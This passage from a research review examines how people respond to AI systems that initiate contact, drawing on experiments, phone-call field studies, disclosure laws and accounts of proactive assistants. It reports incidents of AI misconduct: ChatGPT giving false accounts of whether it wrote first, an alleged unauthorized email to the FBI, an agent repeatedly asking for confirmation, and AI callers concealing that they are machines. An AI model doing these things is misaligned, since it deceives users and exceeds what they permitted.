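The description was also much stronger than anything a recipient would see. Participants were told that Corion acts "completely independently", while a maintainer has to guess how independent a sender is from a few lines of text. In the first experiment, perceived autonomy rose by 63 points out of 100 and threat by about half a point out of 7. As a rough estimate, if threat rises in proportion, an email that raised perceived autonomy by 10 points would raise threat by less than a tenth of a point. The effect on threat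 was even weaker in the fourth experiment.

That calculation could be too low, because participants had nothing at stake. They rated the threat from AI in general after reading about an assistant that had developed an interest in the weather. An agent that finds the maintainer's address and emails them a request could be more unsettling than Corion, even if it seems less autonomous. The calculation could also be too high, because people can worry about what AI will do to future generations without being wary of an email about units of measurement.

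Corion also chose its own goals. This resembles the version of the dataset example in which the model picks its aim within open instructions. In the original version, the research group sets the aim. A maintainer who understands this might see the agent as no more autonomous than a courier and suspect only the group. The experiments on Corion offer no evidence about that reaction.

Each of these experiments provides evidence about one step in a longer process. An email must first make the agent seem autonomous, and that impression must then affect how the recipient reacts. Waytz and colleagues and the cheating-robot study examined how behavior makes a machine seem to have a mind, and Pauketat and colleagues examined how believing a machine is autonomous affects perceived threat. No experiment here followed both steps in the same people. Surprising behavior raised ratings of mind only modestly,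 and large differences in described autonomy had small effects on threat, so the combined effect of one email is probably small for most recipients.

### Whether people mean it literally

Waytz and colleagues told participants in their gadget experiment to take the questions "literally not figuratively". People still rated unpredictable gadgets higher on having a mind, but the rating was still low, at 2.02 on a scale where 1 meant "not at all".

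Waytz and colleagues also scanned the brains of 23 people as they rated similar gadgets. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is often active when people think about other people's minds. Activity there rose and fell with activity in other regions involved in such thinking. The team took this as a sign that people may mean it literally when they describe a gadget as having a mind. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the same region also responds to rewards and failed predictions, and the wider network is also active when people rest.

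People's behavior can suggest a stronger belief that a machine has a mind than their ratings do. Students in a study by Lefkeli and colleagues argued with Cozmo and protested at its suggestions, then gave it low ratings for having a mind. The researchers concluded that the students saw a mind in it but were reluctant to say so. But arguing with a machine is weak evidence of such a belief. Waytz and colleagues cite a survey in which 73% of people said they cursed their computers, and few of them can have thought that this bothered the computer.

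People can also find it useful to treat a machine as having a mind without believing that it has one. In Waytz and colleagues' last experiment, 42 people watched videos of a puppy, a robot, some moving shapes and Clocky. The experimenters told them which two to think of in human terms and which two to describe objectively. Participants felt that they understood and could predict the two they had humanized slightly better.

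A simpler explanation for the high ratings of Corion's autonomy is that participants had just read that it was autonomous. A rating of 75 shows that they had followed the story, not how they would describe a real agent.

A maintainer who says "the agent wanted me to fix the column" may believe the agent has wants, may be using the phrase as a convenient way to predict its next email, or may be referring loosely to the people who run it. In all three cases, the maintainer expects another email if the column stays as it is. The difference matters more when the maintainer objects to being contacted. Someone who meant the people running the agent will look for them, while someone who meant the words literally may try to reason with the agent. If the email doesn't name an operator, both may end up replying to the agent.

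## Field studies of phone calls made by AI

Someone whose phone is ringing has to decide at once whether to answer, while the maintainer in the dataset example can leave an email until tomorrow. Companies have used machines to make calls for years, and some have randomly assigned customers to get calls from a machine or a person. The people who answered had real money or a job at stake, and most did not know they were in a study. Many of the calls also had a commercial purpose, such as selling a loan or collecting a debt.

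Almost all of these people, however, already had dealings with the company that called. The experiments can therefore show what changes when a familiar company replaces a human caller with a machine, or when the caller discloses that it is a machine, but they show much less about calls from an operator the recipient has never heard of.

### Selling a loan with and without disclosure

Luo, Tong and colleagues (*Machines vs. Humans*, 2019) analyzed an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The calls offered borrowers an attractive loan renewal, according to Choi, Huang and colleagues (*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, 2025), so the customers presumably knew the lender. Only some chatbots disclosed that they were chatbots.

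Chatbots that did not disclose that they were machines sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that they were dealing with a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They saw the chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though it was just as competent. Hang-ups did not explain the fall in purchases, so many customers must have listened for a while and then declined.

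Customers complained about the chatbot's ability and warmth. They could do so without suspecting a hidden motive, and the motive behind a sales call is obvious anyway. The fall in purchases, however large, is therefore weak evidence that customers were suspicious.

In *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot*, an article from the Fox School, Luo's business school, Luo says that sales also drop by nearly 80% if a customer realizes the caller is a bot. The published result is about customers who were told. Those who work it out for themselves may be warier to begin with, or may have noticed because the conversation was going badly.

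The 2019 result is now mainly of historical interest. Its chatbots made highly structured calls, and customers with earlier experience of AI, which far more people have today, reacted less badly to disclosure. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a much smaller effect among 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. A chatbot dispatcher phoned the drivers, and disclosing that it was a chatbot reduced their response rate by about 11%. Humanlike features such as interjections increased it.

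The two figures are not comparable enough to show a trend. Drivers who respond to a dispatcher commit to less than borrowers who renew a loan, and drivers need the work that dispatchers offer. The second experiment is also older than it appears, since the paper's manuscript number dates from 2022.

### Collecting a debt

Choi and colleagues studied debt collection calls at a Chinese consumer lender, which uses both human callers and an AI to phone customers who have missed a monthly payment. The AI states the amount overdue and asks for payment within two hours. It then sorts the borrower's answer into one of seven types, such as a request for more time, and gives a matching reply, often with a warning about credit records or further calls. Its voice was easy to recognize as synthetic, so most borrowers presumably knew that an AI was calling.

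The lender ran a randomized test on 147,424 cases in which borrowers were late for the second time and owed about 1,500 yuan (roughly $210) on average. Half heard only from the AI for the first four days of calls and from human callers after that, while the other half heard from humans throughout. The table compares the first call each borrower answered on the first day.

| First answered call | AI caller | Human caller |
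|---|---|---|
| Average length | 28 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Borrower promised to repay | 44% | 65% |
| Borrower repaid at least part the same day | 27% | 45% |
| Same, among those who promised | 34% | 54% |
| Same, among those who did not promise | 22% | 28% |

Calls to borrowers were about as likely to end within ten seconds when the AI made them as when a human did.

The AI obtained fewer promises, but that explains only a small part of the gap in repayment. Suppose it had obtained promises from 65% of borrowers, as the human callers did, and borrowers had kept the extra promises as often as the ones they actually made to it. The share repaying on the same day would have been

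0.65 × 0.34 + 0.35 × 0.22 ≈ 0.30,

or about 30%, still far below 45%. Most of the gap came from what borrowers did afterwards, including those who had given their word.

A promise to pay was also associated with a larger difference in payment when the caller was human. Borrowers who promised a human caller they would pay were 25 percentage points more likely to pay that day than those who made no promise, after adjustment for the time of the call. For the AI, the difference was 13 points. The gap is more striking because, in the lender's records, human callers could count a promise to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI counted only promises to pay the same day.

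Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep a promise made to a machine. Borrowers chose whether to promise, so the comparison cannot prove this. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that people automatically apply the same social rules to machines as to each other. These borrowers may have followed the rule about promises with the AI, but apparently less strictly than with people.

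The harm to repayment lasted after the AI's calls ended. After five days, the lender had recovered 39% of the overdue amount from the borrowers whom the AI called and 51% from the others. (These figures discount later payments slightly.) Human callers then took over and closed most of the gap, but after a year the lender had still recovered less from the AI's group, 80.2% compared with 80.9%. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also more likely to miss their next monthly payment (62.7% compared with 60.4%), and a difference of 1.3 percentage points remained at the twelfth payment.

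Four days of AI calls still had an effect a year later, and Choi and colleagues think this is because contact with the AI alienated borrowers from the company. To check whether any ineffective first call would do the same, they looked at borrowers who first heard from a human at a weekend, when calls are less effective, or from an inexperienced human caller. Both groups paid less at first but caught up within days. However, a weekend start reduced the first day's recovery by only 1.5 points, compared with 9 points for the AI. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a human caller as ineffective as the AI might have done the same lasting damage.

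A more ordinary explanation is that borrowers who got through the first few days without paying learned that they could. Some might also have thought the lender cared less about the money when it switched to a machine, because it always gave first-time late payers to human callers. Choi and colleagues doubt that borrowers would still believe this after nearly a year of calls from humans.

The AI did no better when it kept a case permanently, as it did with debts of 300 yuan or less in principal. This cutoff allowed a comparison between borrowers just below and just above it. A month after the due date, the lender had recovered 9 percentage points less from those just below it, and after a year 5 percentage points less.

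Improving the software helped only briefly. One series of upgrades raised the AI's collections over the first five days by 3 points, but human callers then collected correspondingly less, and the long-term damage did not shrink measurably. All of these versions date from 2021 and 2022 and chose from prepared replies. A current voice agent might handle the conversation better, but it is less clear that borrowers would feel more bound by a promise to it.

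The lender's calls come closest of any in these experiments to combining an agenda with timing tied to the AI's task. The AI called to collect overdue payments after borrowers had missed them. But the human callers phoned for the same reason at the same stage, so the experiment can't show how the timing itself affected borrowers.

### Calls that people expected

Job applicants in the Philippines were much more willing to talk to an AI. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications for customer service jobs to three groups: 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The agent, called Anna AI, used a large language model and could ask follow-up questions. It immediately disclosed that it was an AI, and it explained that a human would make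 the hiring decision.

Only 5% of applicants ended the interview because they were unwilling to speak to an AI, while the agent had technical problems in 7% of cases. Applicants assigned to the AI received job offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those assigned to a human. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision finds no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Because human recruiters made the offers, these results show that the AI gathered useful information but don't show whether applicants trusted it.

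The applicants' own choices are better evidence. When the firm let them choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* lists fairness, a more standardized interview and convenience as possible reasons. Some applicants may also have picked the AI because it was already on the phone with them. The AI phoned applicants who did not choose in time, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted.

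In a survey after the interviews, applicants found the AI less natural than a human recruiter but about equally stressful and comfortable to talk to. They were less likely to report gender discrimination after an AI interview (3.30%) than after a human one (5.98%). If that difference is real, the AI made some applicants less worried about prejudice in the interviewer. Only 14% of invited applicants completed the survey, however, and they may not have been typical.

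These applicants had asked for work, received an invitation and had a good reason to stay on the phone. About a quarter of those assigned to the AI took its call at one of the firm's own recruitment sites. The call was barely a first contact, so the applicants' patience is little evidence of how they would treat an AI that phoned to sell them something, or of whether people have stopped minding AI callers since 2019.

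It is less clear that recipients have requested regular check-in calls, since the service decides when to ring. In *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI*, Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023) studied CareCall, which phones socially isolated people in South Korea for two or three minutes once or twice a week. A language model holds an open-ended conversation about daily life, and the system then summarizes the person's meals, sleep and health for the staff who monitor the calls. In Seoul, 301 middle-aged people living alone received the calls in the summer of 2022. Public officials who already looked after them had recommended them for the project, and all had consented.

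This study had no random assignment and no comparison group. Jo and colleagues observed 14 recipients in discussions run by the city government, and interviewed five recipients, five monitoring staff and ten developers. The recipients in the discussions had missed no more than a week of calls, so the discussions left out people who disliked CareCall enough to stop answering.

Participants valued being asked about their health, and several liked that the caller was a machine. One found it hard to turn down friends who phoned to suggest dinner, but didn't feel that discomfort with the AI. Another felt sorry for a public health officer who had to call at the weekend. These participants were relieved to feel little obligation to the AI, though the same weak sense of obligation may have made it a poor debt collector.

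Some recipients relied on CareCall for help it could not give. Many wanted it to detect an emergency and call for help, which the developers had decided not to offer because they could not guarantee it. One member of the monitoring staff described a person who kept telling the AI that they were ill and short of money and wanted to talk to someone who could help, but the AI could only ask why they didn't see a doctor. Others found it impersonal because it forgot what they had told it. One had mentioned a backache and found that the next call proceeded "as if we had never talked about that".

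A randomized trial could separate these effects from the enthusiasm of regular users. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* describes a registered randomized trial in South Korea that recruits from four community welfare centers and measures loneliness and wellbeing.

### When to say that the caller is a machine

The borrowers and job applicants soon learned that an AI was calling them, but a radio host in Brisbane, by her account, took several minutes to realize it. *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026), from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center on automated decision-making, describes how an AI that called itself "Daniel" phoned her shortly before a live broadcast and tried to talk about selling property. The caller did not say at the start that it was an AI or that it was recording,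 although Australian law generally requires people to disclose a recording before the conversation begins.

This call resembles the dataset email more than any of the experiments do, because it came from an apparent stranger with an agenda. But it is a single story from someone who talks about such things on air for a living. It shows that an AI can now pass for a person for minutes in an ordinary sales call, but not how often this happens or how most people feel about it afterwards.

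Disclosure in the first sentence would have saved the host those minutes. It might also have ended the call, which an operator that earns money from sales has reason to avoid. Jean Burgess, a researcher at the ADM+S Centre, points out that operators can instruct such an agent to stay in its role and steer the conversation back to business. The agent may then avoid giving a clear answer even to a direct question.

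Luo and colleagues found that disclosing the AI later in the call reduced the loss of sales, but sales don't measure any trust lost through the delay. Someone who chats with Daniel for five minutes and then learns that Daniel is an AI may reinterpret the friendly opening as a tactic, as persuasion knowledge theory predicts. Choi and colleagues note that the loan experiment recorded one response, within a minute. A customer who accepted the loan but felt deceived that evening would have counted as a success.

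Operators lose sales when disclosure comes early, but when it comes late, recipients lose time and may decide differently than they would have if told earlier. Operators who time disclosure only by its effect on sales will therefore tend to disclose too late for the recipient.

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment in which 4,100 people heard recordings or read transcripts of scam calls. Frequent users of AI were no better at identifying AI voices than people who had never used it, according to the team's summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*. The strongest predictor of whether participants would comply was how persuasive they found the caller, whether they thought it was an AI or a human.

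The last result suggests that recognizing a machine may matter less than it did to the loan customers in 2019. However, the participants knew they were in a study and had no money at stake. They also judged for themselves whether the voice was artificial, whereas the loan customers had been told.

If people can't tell whether a caller is an AI, honest callers may suffer too. Choi and colleagues raise the possibility that people will come to assume every caller is an AI and cooperate less with all of them. The ADM+S Centre likewise warns that people may avoid phone calls altogether or grow more suspicious of legitimate ones.

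Some laws limit operators' choice about whether and when to disclose that a caller is an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must know by the time of the first interaction, which rules out disclosure halfway through a call. The Act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for this duty, which also covers written messages. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Calls that use them generally need the recipient's prior consent and must identify the business responsible at the start. The ruling did not require callers to disclose that they are AI. For written messages, a California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot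 online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

None of these rules requires the caller to explain why it is calling at that moment. *Justification for AI Use* (2025), a field experiment registered by the University of Cologne, compares a neutral introduction with an alternative in customer service calls that an AI handles from beginning to end. As its title implies, the trial concerns reasons for using an AI rather than reasons for calling now. Still, it tests the idea that disclosure itself matters less than the wording around it.

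### What purchases, repayments and hang-ups reveal about trust

A customer who renews a loan over the phone relies on the caller to describe the terms accurately, so the purchase involves some trust. It also depends on whether the customer needs money and how easy it is to say no. Refusing a machine is less awkward than refusing a friendly person, so disclosure could reduce sales even if customers believed everything the chatbot said. Random assignment shows that disclosure caused the fall in sales, but not whether it did so by reducing trust or by making it easier to refuse.

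Repayment is an even less direct measure. Borrowers already knew they owed the money, and they could have believed everything the AI told them and still not paid. The AI seems to have been unable to make them feel obliged to pay. A lender might reasonably call this a failure of persuasion, but it would be wrong to describe all the borrowers who didn't pay as distrustful.

Compliance is also hard to interpret. Someone who follows a scammer's instructions trusts the caller by any behavioral measure, and so does a lonely person who expects CareCall to send an ambulance, but neither caller deserves that reliance. A higher response rate is good for the operator, but whether it is good for the recipient depends on the purpose of the call and what the caller can do.

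Hang-ups are hard to interpret as a sign of rejection. A person may hang up because they are driving, while another may stay on the line without taking part. In 22% of the debt collection AI's calls, the AI ended the conversation after a long silence. Those borrowers may not have hung up, but they were hardly engaged. Early hang-ups alone would suggest that borrowers accepted the AI as readily as a human caller, which the rest of the data contradicts.

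The figures for promises and call length describe only borrowers who picked up at least once, so they probably leave out many of the wariest people. On the first day of calls, borrowers answered only 14% of the AI's calls and 16% of those from humans, although the lender phoned each of them about five or six times that day. The figures for money recovered include everyone, which makes them a more reliable measure of the AI's overall effect.

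None of the field experiments reports a direct measure of suspicion or perceived agency. Luo and colleagues came closest by measuring how knowledgeable and empathetic customers found the chatbot, but a customer can find a caller ignorant and cold without suspecting it of hiding anything. None of the experiments compared an AI that called customers with one that waited for customers to call. Their results concern whether a person or an AI makes the call, and when the AI discloses that it is an AI.

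Applying these findings to the dataset maintainer takes some guesswork. The maintainer has no contract with the research group and no job to gain from it, so a disclosed AI might do worse than it did with applicants. But correcting a column is easier than repaying a debt, and the maintainer can check the claim without trusting the sender. The finding about obligation seems the most likely to carry over. A maintainer who would feel rude ignoring a colleague's careful report may not feel rude ignoring an agent's, even if they believe it and have nothing against the agent.

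The research group might not notice the harm until later. If the maintainer reacts as the lender's borrowers did, they could also be slightly less cooperative when a member of the group writes to them the following month about something else. Among the borrowers, this spillover was only 1 to 2 percentage points for each later payment, and it followed repeated calls about money they owed, so a single polite email would probably have a much smaller effect.

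## What users expect and report when their own assistant writes first

The borrowers and truck drivers in the field experiments had no say in who phoned them. People who use an assistant such as ChatGPT have usually chosen it, told it things about themselves and learned where its settings are. When it writes first, they know the sender, but they may not know why it wrote or remember agreeing to receive its messages.

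### What people said they would accept

Before assistants could do much unasked, researchers had to rely on what people said they would want. *Exploring User Expectations of Proactive AI Systems* (Meurisch, Müller and colleagues, 2020) draws on 3,168 responses collected from 272 people during their daily lives. The study covered different uses for an assistant and different levels of initiative. People expected a proactive system to leave them in control, be open about what it was doing and take their situation into account.

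Someone answering during a hectic afternoon knows how welcome an interruption would be, so these answers are better evidence than a questionnaire filled in at leisure. But the 3,168 answers reflect the views of only 272 people, who gave about 12 each on average. People were also guessing how they would react, since few can have owned an assistant that did much unprompted in 2020.

In *Understanding Circumstances for Desirable Proactive Behaviour of Voice Assistants*, Zargham, Reicherts and colleagues (2022) interviewed people about storyboards that showed a smart speaker talking unprompted in eight everyday situations. Participants particularly valued the speaker's interventions about their health.

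In a 2016 field study of a workplace AI assistant, Liao and colleagues found that its proactive help risked interrupting people and often went unused.

Answers to such surveys probably depend a lot on how the question describes the assistant. "Would you like your assistant to tell you about an unpaid bill?" and "Would you like your assistant to read your email while you sleep?" can describe the same feature, but the first presumably gets more support. A poll about acting without permission would also need to specify what the user had told the assistant, because participants' preferences in Oh and colleagues' study largely depended on that.

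### Messages that users could not explain

In September 2024, a Reddit user called SentuBill posted a conversation that ChatGPT appeared to have started. It opened with "How was your first week at high school?" When SentuBill asked whether it had messaged first, ChatGPT replied that it had, because it wanted to check in. It added that SentuBill could say if they would rather start conversations themselves.

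Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to ChatGPT 'Coming Alive' Fears* (2024) quotes OpenAI's explanation from the news site Futurism. The model was responding to a message that had failed to send properly and appeared blank, so it either produced something generic or drew on its memory of the user. To SentuBill, ChatGPT seemed to have written first, but it was replying to an empty message. Its claim that it had written to check in was therefore plausible but false.

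Reactions from other Reddit users varied widely. One had asked ChatGPT about some health symptoms and was badly frightened a week later when it messaged to ask how they were feeling. Another called the idea "kinda awesome" and thought that any form of empathy could make someone's day. Some advised others to be careful about what they told the chatbot in future. That advice is the closest the discussion comes to evidence of trust as shown in behavior, since people who followed it would rely on ChatGPT less.

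The alarm fits the theory that people see more purpose in a machine when they can't explain what it does. But the question about symptoms also reminded its recipient that ChatGPT had stored something private. The fright could have come from that reminder, the timing or both. The theory also predicts that OpenAI's explanation would make ChatGPT seem less purposeful to the people who had received these messages, but it is unclear whether it did.

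Similar reports appeared again in December 2025. Cubbins, a writer for the technology site PiunikaWeb, described a screenshot of a new chat that ChatGPT had opened by offering help with "worldbuilding" and "what-if" scenarios. When asked about it, ChatGPT replied that it "cannot initiate contact" and that the message had continued an earlier thread. In response to a second post, other people said they had also received unrequested messages.

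Cubbins concluded that this was a bug, perhaps the old one returning, but OpenAI's 2024 statement can't establish the cause of something that happened 15 months later. Another possible cause is that ChatGPT could by then run scheduled tasks, send notifications about them, and prepare daily updates. A user who had forgotten setting up a task might mistake its normal message for a strange one. Cubbins suggested that OpenAI label such messages, for example with "Triggered by Task".

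A label from the app would be more reliable than an explanation from the model. In 2024, ChatGPT said it had started a conversation when, according to OpenAI, it had not. In 2025, it said it could not start one at all. In a complaint on OpenAI's forum titled *UX/UI Issue*, a user reported that ChatGPT had twice denied having notification features, despite screenshots showing them switched on. The model may have had no information about the app's settings, but an assistant that denies something visible on the screen may seem to the user to be hiding something. A suspicious user would naturally ask the assistant why it wrote, and in these cases the answer could easily have made the suspicion worse.

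### Products that people switch on

The daily updates came from Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in 2025. Pulse did research overnight, based on the user's past chats, and presented the results in the morning. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, users could request topics the evening before, and Pulse could read their email and calendar only if they turned on access. At a briefing that the newsletter Platformer attended, the product team showed examples such as research on Halloween costumes and sightseeing ideas for a trip. In its launch announcement, OpenAI warned that some suggestions, such as tips for a project the user had already finished, would "miss the mark".

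OpenAI later decided to retire Pulse and move daily updates into scheduled tasks. It said that proactive features had been most useful when they were personal, led to action and let the user direct them, and that people had used tasks heavily. It published no figures, and a company has reasons to present the closure of a product as a lesson learned. Still, the lesson agrees with the older research on expectations, in which people wanted control. It also favors a less proactive kind of message, because a scheduled briefing arrives when the user has asked for it.

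Dots, which OpenAI launched on September 29, 2026, have much more freedom over when to write. A user gives their Dot a goal, connects apps to it and defines what it can do on its own. Between conversations, it looks through those apps for ways to help. In late October, some subscribers in the United States got the option to have their Dot text them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say that it will also "text you proactively with updates that may be relevant".

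*Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats one of OpenAI's examples. A tester's Dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. The timing of the alert was tied to the task, because it came from what the Dot found in its own background work. But the alert served the tester's own aim, and he stood to be paid. OpenAI picked this best case for its launch, and Reynar was writing for a company that sells its own workplace AI.

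Ortiz, a reporter, gives a more independent account. A self-described skeptic who had rarely found agents useful, Ortiz opened the tab at random and set up a Dot. Without further input, the Dot began sending notifications about things it had noticed, which "honestly amazed" Ortiz. The article doesn't describe these notifications, so readers can't judge whether they deserved the praise. But the unrequested messages changed Ortiz's mind, rather than the Dot's performance on an assigned task.

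The Reddit user with the health symptoms also received a message that drew on personal information at an unexpected moment, and found it frightening. Ortiz, however, had just switched on a product that promises such messages. Consent may explain the different reactions, but so might the content of the messages, two more years of living with AI, or the fact that Ortiz tries new software for a living.

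Early users of Meta's rival agent, Muse, were often pleased as well. Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, had been slow to warm to AI but liked how quickly Muse made new users comfortable. A mascot greets them, and they don't face an empty page or have to learn how to write prompts. An assistant that speaks first can save people from having to decide what to ask for. This benefit would not show up in experiments on offers of help if participants already had a task. Siegler (2026), in *Meta's Amusing Muse*, was also enthusiastic but wondered whether Meta could keep people using it.

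### When the assistant wants an answer

Many unrequested messages from an assistant are requests for permission. A new Dot starts with little more than its own virtual computer and asks for access to other tools as tasks require them. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that these requests "felt natural" rather than annoying. They arrived when there was a visible reason for them, and they let Voorhees expand the Dot's access gradually.

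A developer building an agent on OpenAI's models had a worse experience. In *Constantly asking for permission*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the developer complains that the agent, running on GPT-5 or GPT-4.1, kept asking for confirmation of things already confirmed, until it could no longer get anything done. This is weak evidence about Dots, because the agent was home-made and used older models. But it does suggest that the number of requests is a poor measure of annoyance, since the developer was repeating an answer while Voorhees was answering new questions.

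An agent that asks too few questions also creates work, because someone then has to check what it did. In February, early users of always-on agents told Fortune (2026) that the agents were unpredictable and took a lot of work to manage. Agents have improved since, but a user who has to supervise one all day may prefer to answer a few extra questions.

*WIRED* headlined its review of Muse "Meta's Muse Is Better at Surveilling Than Helping Me", and a summary under the same title on the website ClawBeat (2026) lists Muse's constant prompts for more personal information among the privacy concerns. Meta also uses people's data to train its models unless they opt out. Users can edit Muse's memory of them but can't turn it off completely.

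Of the messages these products send, these prompts come closest to serving the company's own agenda. Access to a user's inbox helps Muse manage their email, but it may also serve Meta's interests, and the user can't tell from the prompt which purpose led to it. Muse's conversation is meant to feel like texting a friend. Persuasion knowledge theory predicts that a user who comes to see the questions as data collection will reinterpret that friendliness as a tactic.

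A Dot's request to read a calendar may look much the same as one from Muse, but Voorhees took such requests as good manners, whereas *WIRED*'s reviewer evidently saw surveillance. The frequency of the requests could explain the difference, as could Meta's reputation as a company that makes its money from advertising. If reputation does explain it, users judge their assistant's messages partly by who operates it, just as the dataset maintainer would want to know which research group was behind the email.

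### The alleged email to the FBI

On September 20, 2026, X user Katie Miller shared screenshots from a Reddit discussion and wrote that a Reddit user was "freaking out" because ChatGPT had emailed the FBI without being prompted. The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT reporting that it had searched a connected Gmail account and sent an email, then promising no more unauthorized actions. The post drew more than 8.2 million views. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026), there was no independent evidence that the email was sent. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) also presented the story as a user's claim.

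Even if the screenshots are genuine, ChatGPT's confession in them is weak evidence that it sent the email. ChatGPT had already falsely denied writing some messages and falsely admitted to writing others, and a model accused of sending an email may well apologize whether or not it did. The account's "sent" folder would be much better evidence.

If the claim is true, an AI emailed the FBI in its user's name without the user's consent. The other messages in this section could only startle or annoy the users who received them. An email to the police could have consequences for the user that an apology would not undo, and the police might reasonably assume that the user wrote it.

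The user's reported distress fits Oh and colleagues' finding that overstepping sharply reduces trust. A promise from ChatGPT would probably do little to repair the damage, and disconnecting Gmail would protect the user better. The Dots that OpenAI launched nine days later have a similar technical limit. Southern writes that between conversations, they can read connected apps but not act in them. That should prevent unapproved emails during background research, though a Dot can still send email during a task where the user has allowed it.

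### Stated preferences, actual use and missing users

In Zargham, Reicherts and colleagues' interviews, people especially valued a machine that spoke up about health. Two years later, a Reddit user was terrified when ChatGPT sent them an unprompted message about their health. One person's reaction doesn't show how others would respond, but a storyboard leaves out two things that this user faced. They had real symptoms and didn't know why ChatGPT had written, while the interviewees had no symptoms at stake and knew why the speaker in the picture was talking.

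People can also underestimate how much they will like an assistant that writes first. Ortiz would presumably have told a survey in the summer of 2026 that proactive agents were of little use, but was won over after trying one on a whim. People who imagine bad messages may reject the idea of such an assistant, then accept one because its first few messages happen to be good.

High download counts don't show which reaction is more common. ClawBeat reported that Muse had over 900,000 downloads in its first week. Those people were curious about a free product that Meta was promoting on Instagram and WhatsApp, and someone can use Muse happily with its notifications muted. A better measure of acceptance would be how many users turn off unrequested messages and how often the rest act on them. OpenAI and Meta could measure both.

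Viral posts are an even worse guide to how often something happens. If an assistant has 100 million users and a fault sends a baffling message to one in 100,000 of them, 1,000 people receive it. That is easily enough to fill several Reddit threads, even though 99.999% of users saw nothing. The threads also attract people who had the same experience, or think they did. The 8.2 million views of the FBI story measure interest in the allegation, not how many people believed it or stopped trusting ChatGPT.

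Reviewers have the opposite bias, toward enthusiasm. They chose to try the product, they know how to change its settings, and they often publish within days. Voorhees wrote in the week Dots launched, and Radochia after one week with Muse. Someone who set up an agent, found its alerts dull and forgot about it is unlikely to write an article or a Reddit post. Combining the alarm in viral posts with the enthusiasm in reviews therefore doesn't show the typical reaction, because both leave out people who had no strong reaction.

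Both also come mostly from people who chose to use an assistant. That will start to change on January 13, 2027, when OpenAI plans to turn Dots on by default for its enterprise customers. Some employees may then get unrequested messages from an agent that their employer agreed to. They will be users by the definition here, but like strangers, they won't have agreed to the agent themselves, so the favorable reviews of 2026 are a weak basis for predicting how they will react.

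## Long-term studies of companions that start conversations

The reviews of Dots and Muse appeared within days of launch, too early to show how people feel after months of software messaging them first. Most of the longer studies are about companions, chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or everyday talk. A companion can send a message when it has no task to report on, so the user has to find some other reason for it.

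### A month with a chatbot that had goals

Yun and colleagues built a companion called Day and had 22 adults chat with it for about a month in the summer of 2025. The participants completed about 192 sessions, totaling 75 hours of conversation. The study required only eight five-minute sessions from each person, but participants spent 3.4 hours on average. They chose when to open the chat, and Day then spoke first. The study therefore provides more evidence about who steers a conversation than about being interrupted.

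Before each session, one language model processed the participant's whole chat history. It produced a psychological profile, a list of memories to mention, advice on how to talk to the participant and a few goals for the conversation. One such goal was to understand the roots of a participant's guilt and how it affected their relationships. A second model used all of this material to write Day's messages.

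Because these goals served the researchers, Day had an agenda separate from the participants' own. The researchers also used the transcripts to study how well language models extract people's values from casual talk. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI for research and that others might read the conversations, but not that Day had goals for each session.

Day also followed one of two strategies. In the first, it stayed on a topic and kept probing, even if the participant tried to deflect. In the second, it changed the subject often and would say it was bored. The researchers switched everyone from the first strategy to the second on July 22 and back a month later, so 18 of the 22 participants experienced both. Because the strategies were switched by date rather than assigned at random, differences between them may partly reflect how long people had known Day.

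### What made Day seem intentional

Half the participants said Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, largely because of how it asked questions. One felt "pushed" by the rapid questions and needed time to relax. Another grew frustrated when Day changed topics "every 5 answers". Four participants liked its initiative, including one who thought it asked better follow-up questions than people do.

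Day seemed especially independent when it resisted what a participant was doing. When one man tried to drop a topic, Day replied, "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now". This startled him because he did not expect a tool to object. Day seemed to want to talk about something else while a woman was venting about a problem, and she decided it had "a mind of its own".

Both behaviors came from Day's prompt, which included "C'mon, that's it? Gimme something more" as a model reply to a short answer and allowed Day to change the subject when bored. The researchers had therefore specifically requested some of the behavior that participants found least machinelike.

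According to Yun and colleagues, memory was the strongest sign of agency. Thirteen participants became more forthcoming when Day remembered details about them, though one found it unsettling that Day remembered more than any friend would. Repetition made Day seem less like an agent. Eight participants found it "fake", more like a script than a partner, when it kept returning to the same topics. An AI that objects once to dropping a subject can seem to have a will, but it seems more like a program if it keeps objecting. Similarly, a maintainer might think an agent had a purpose in first emailing about a column, but see the email as merely automatic by the fourth time.

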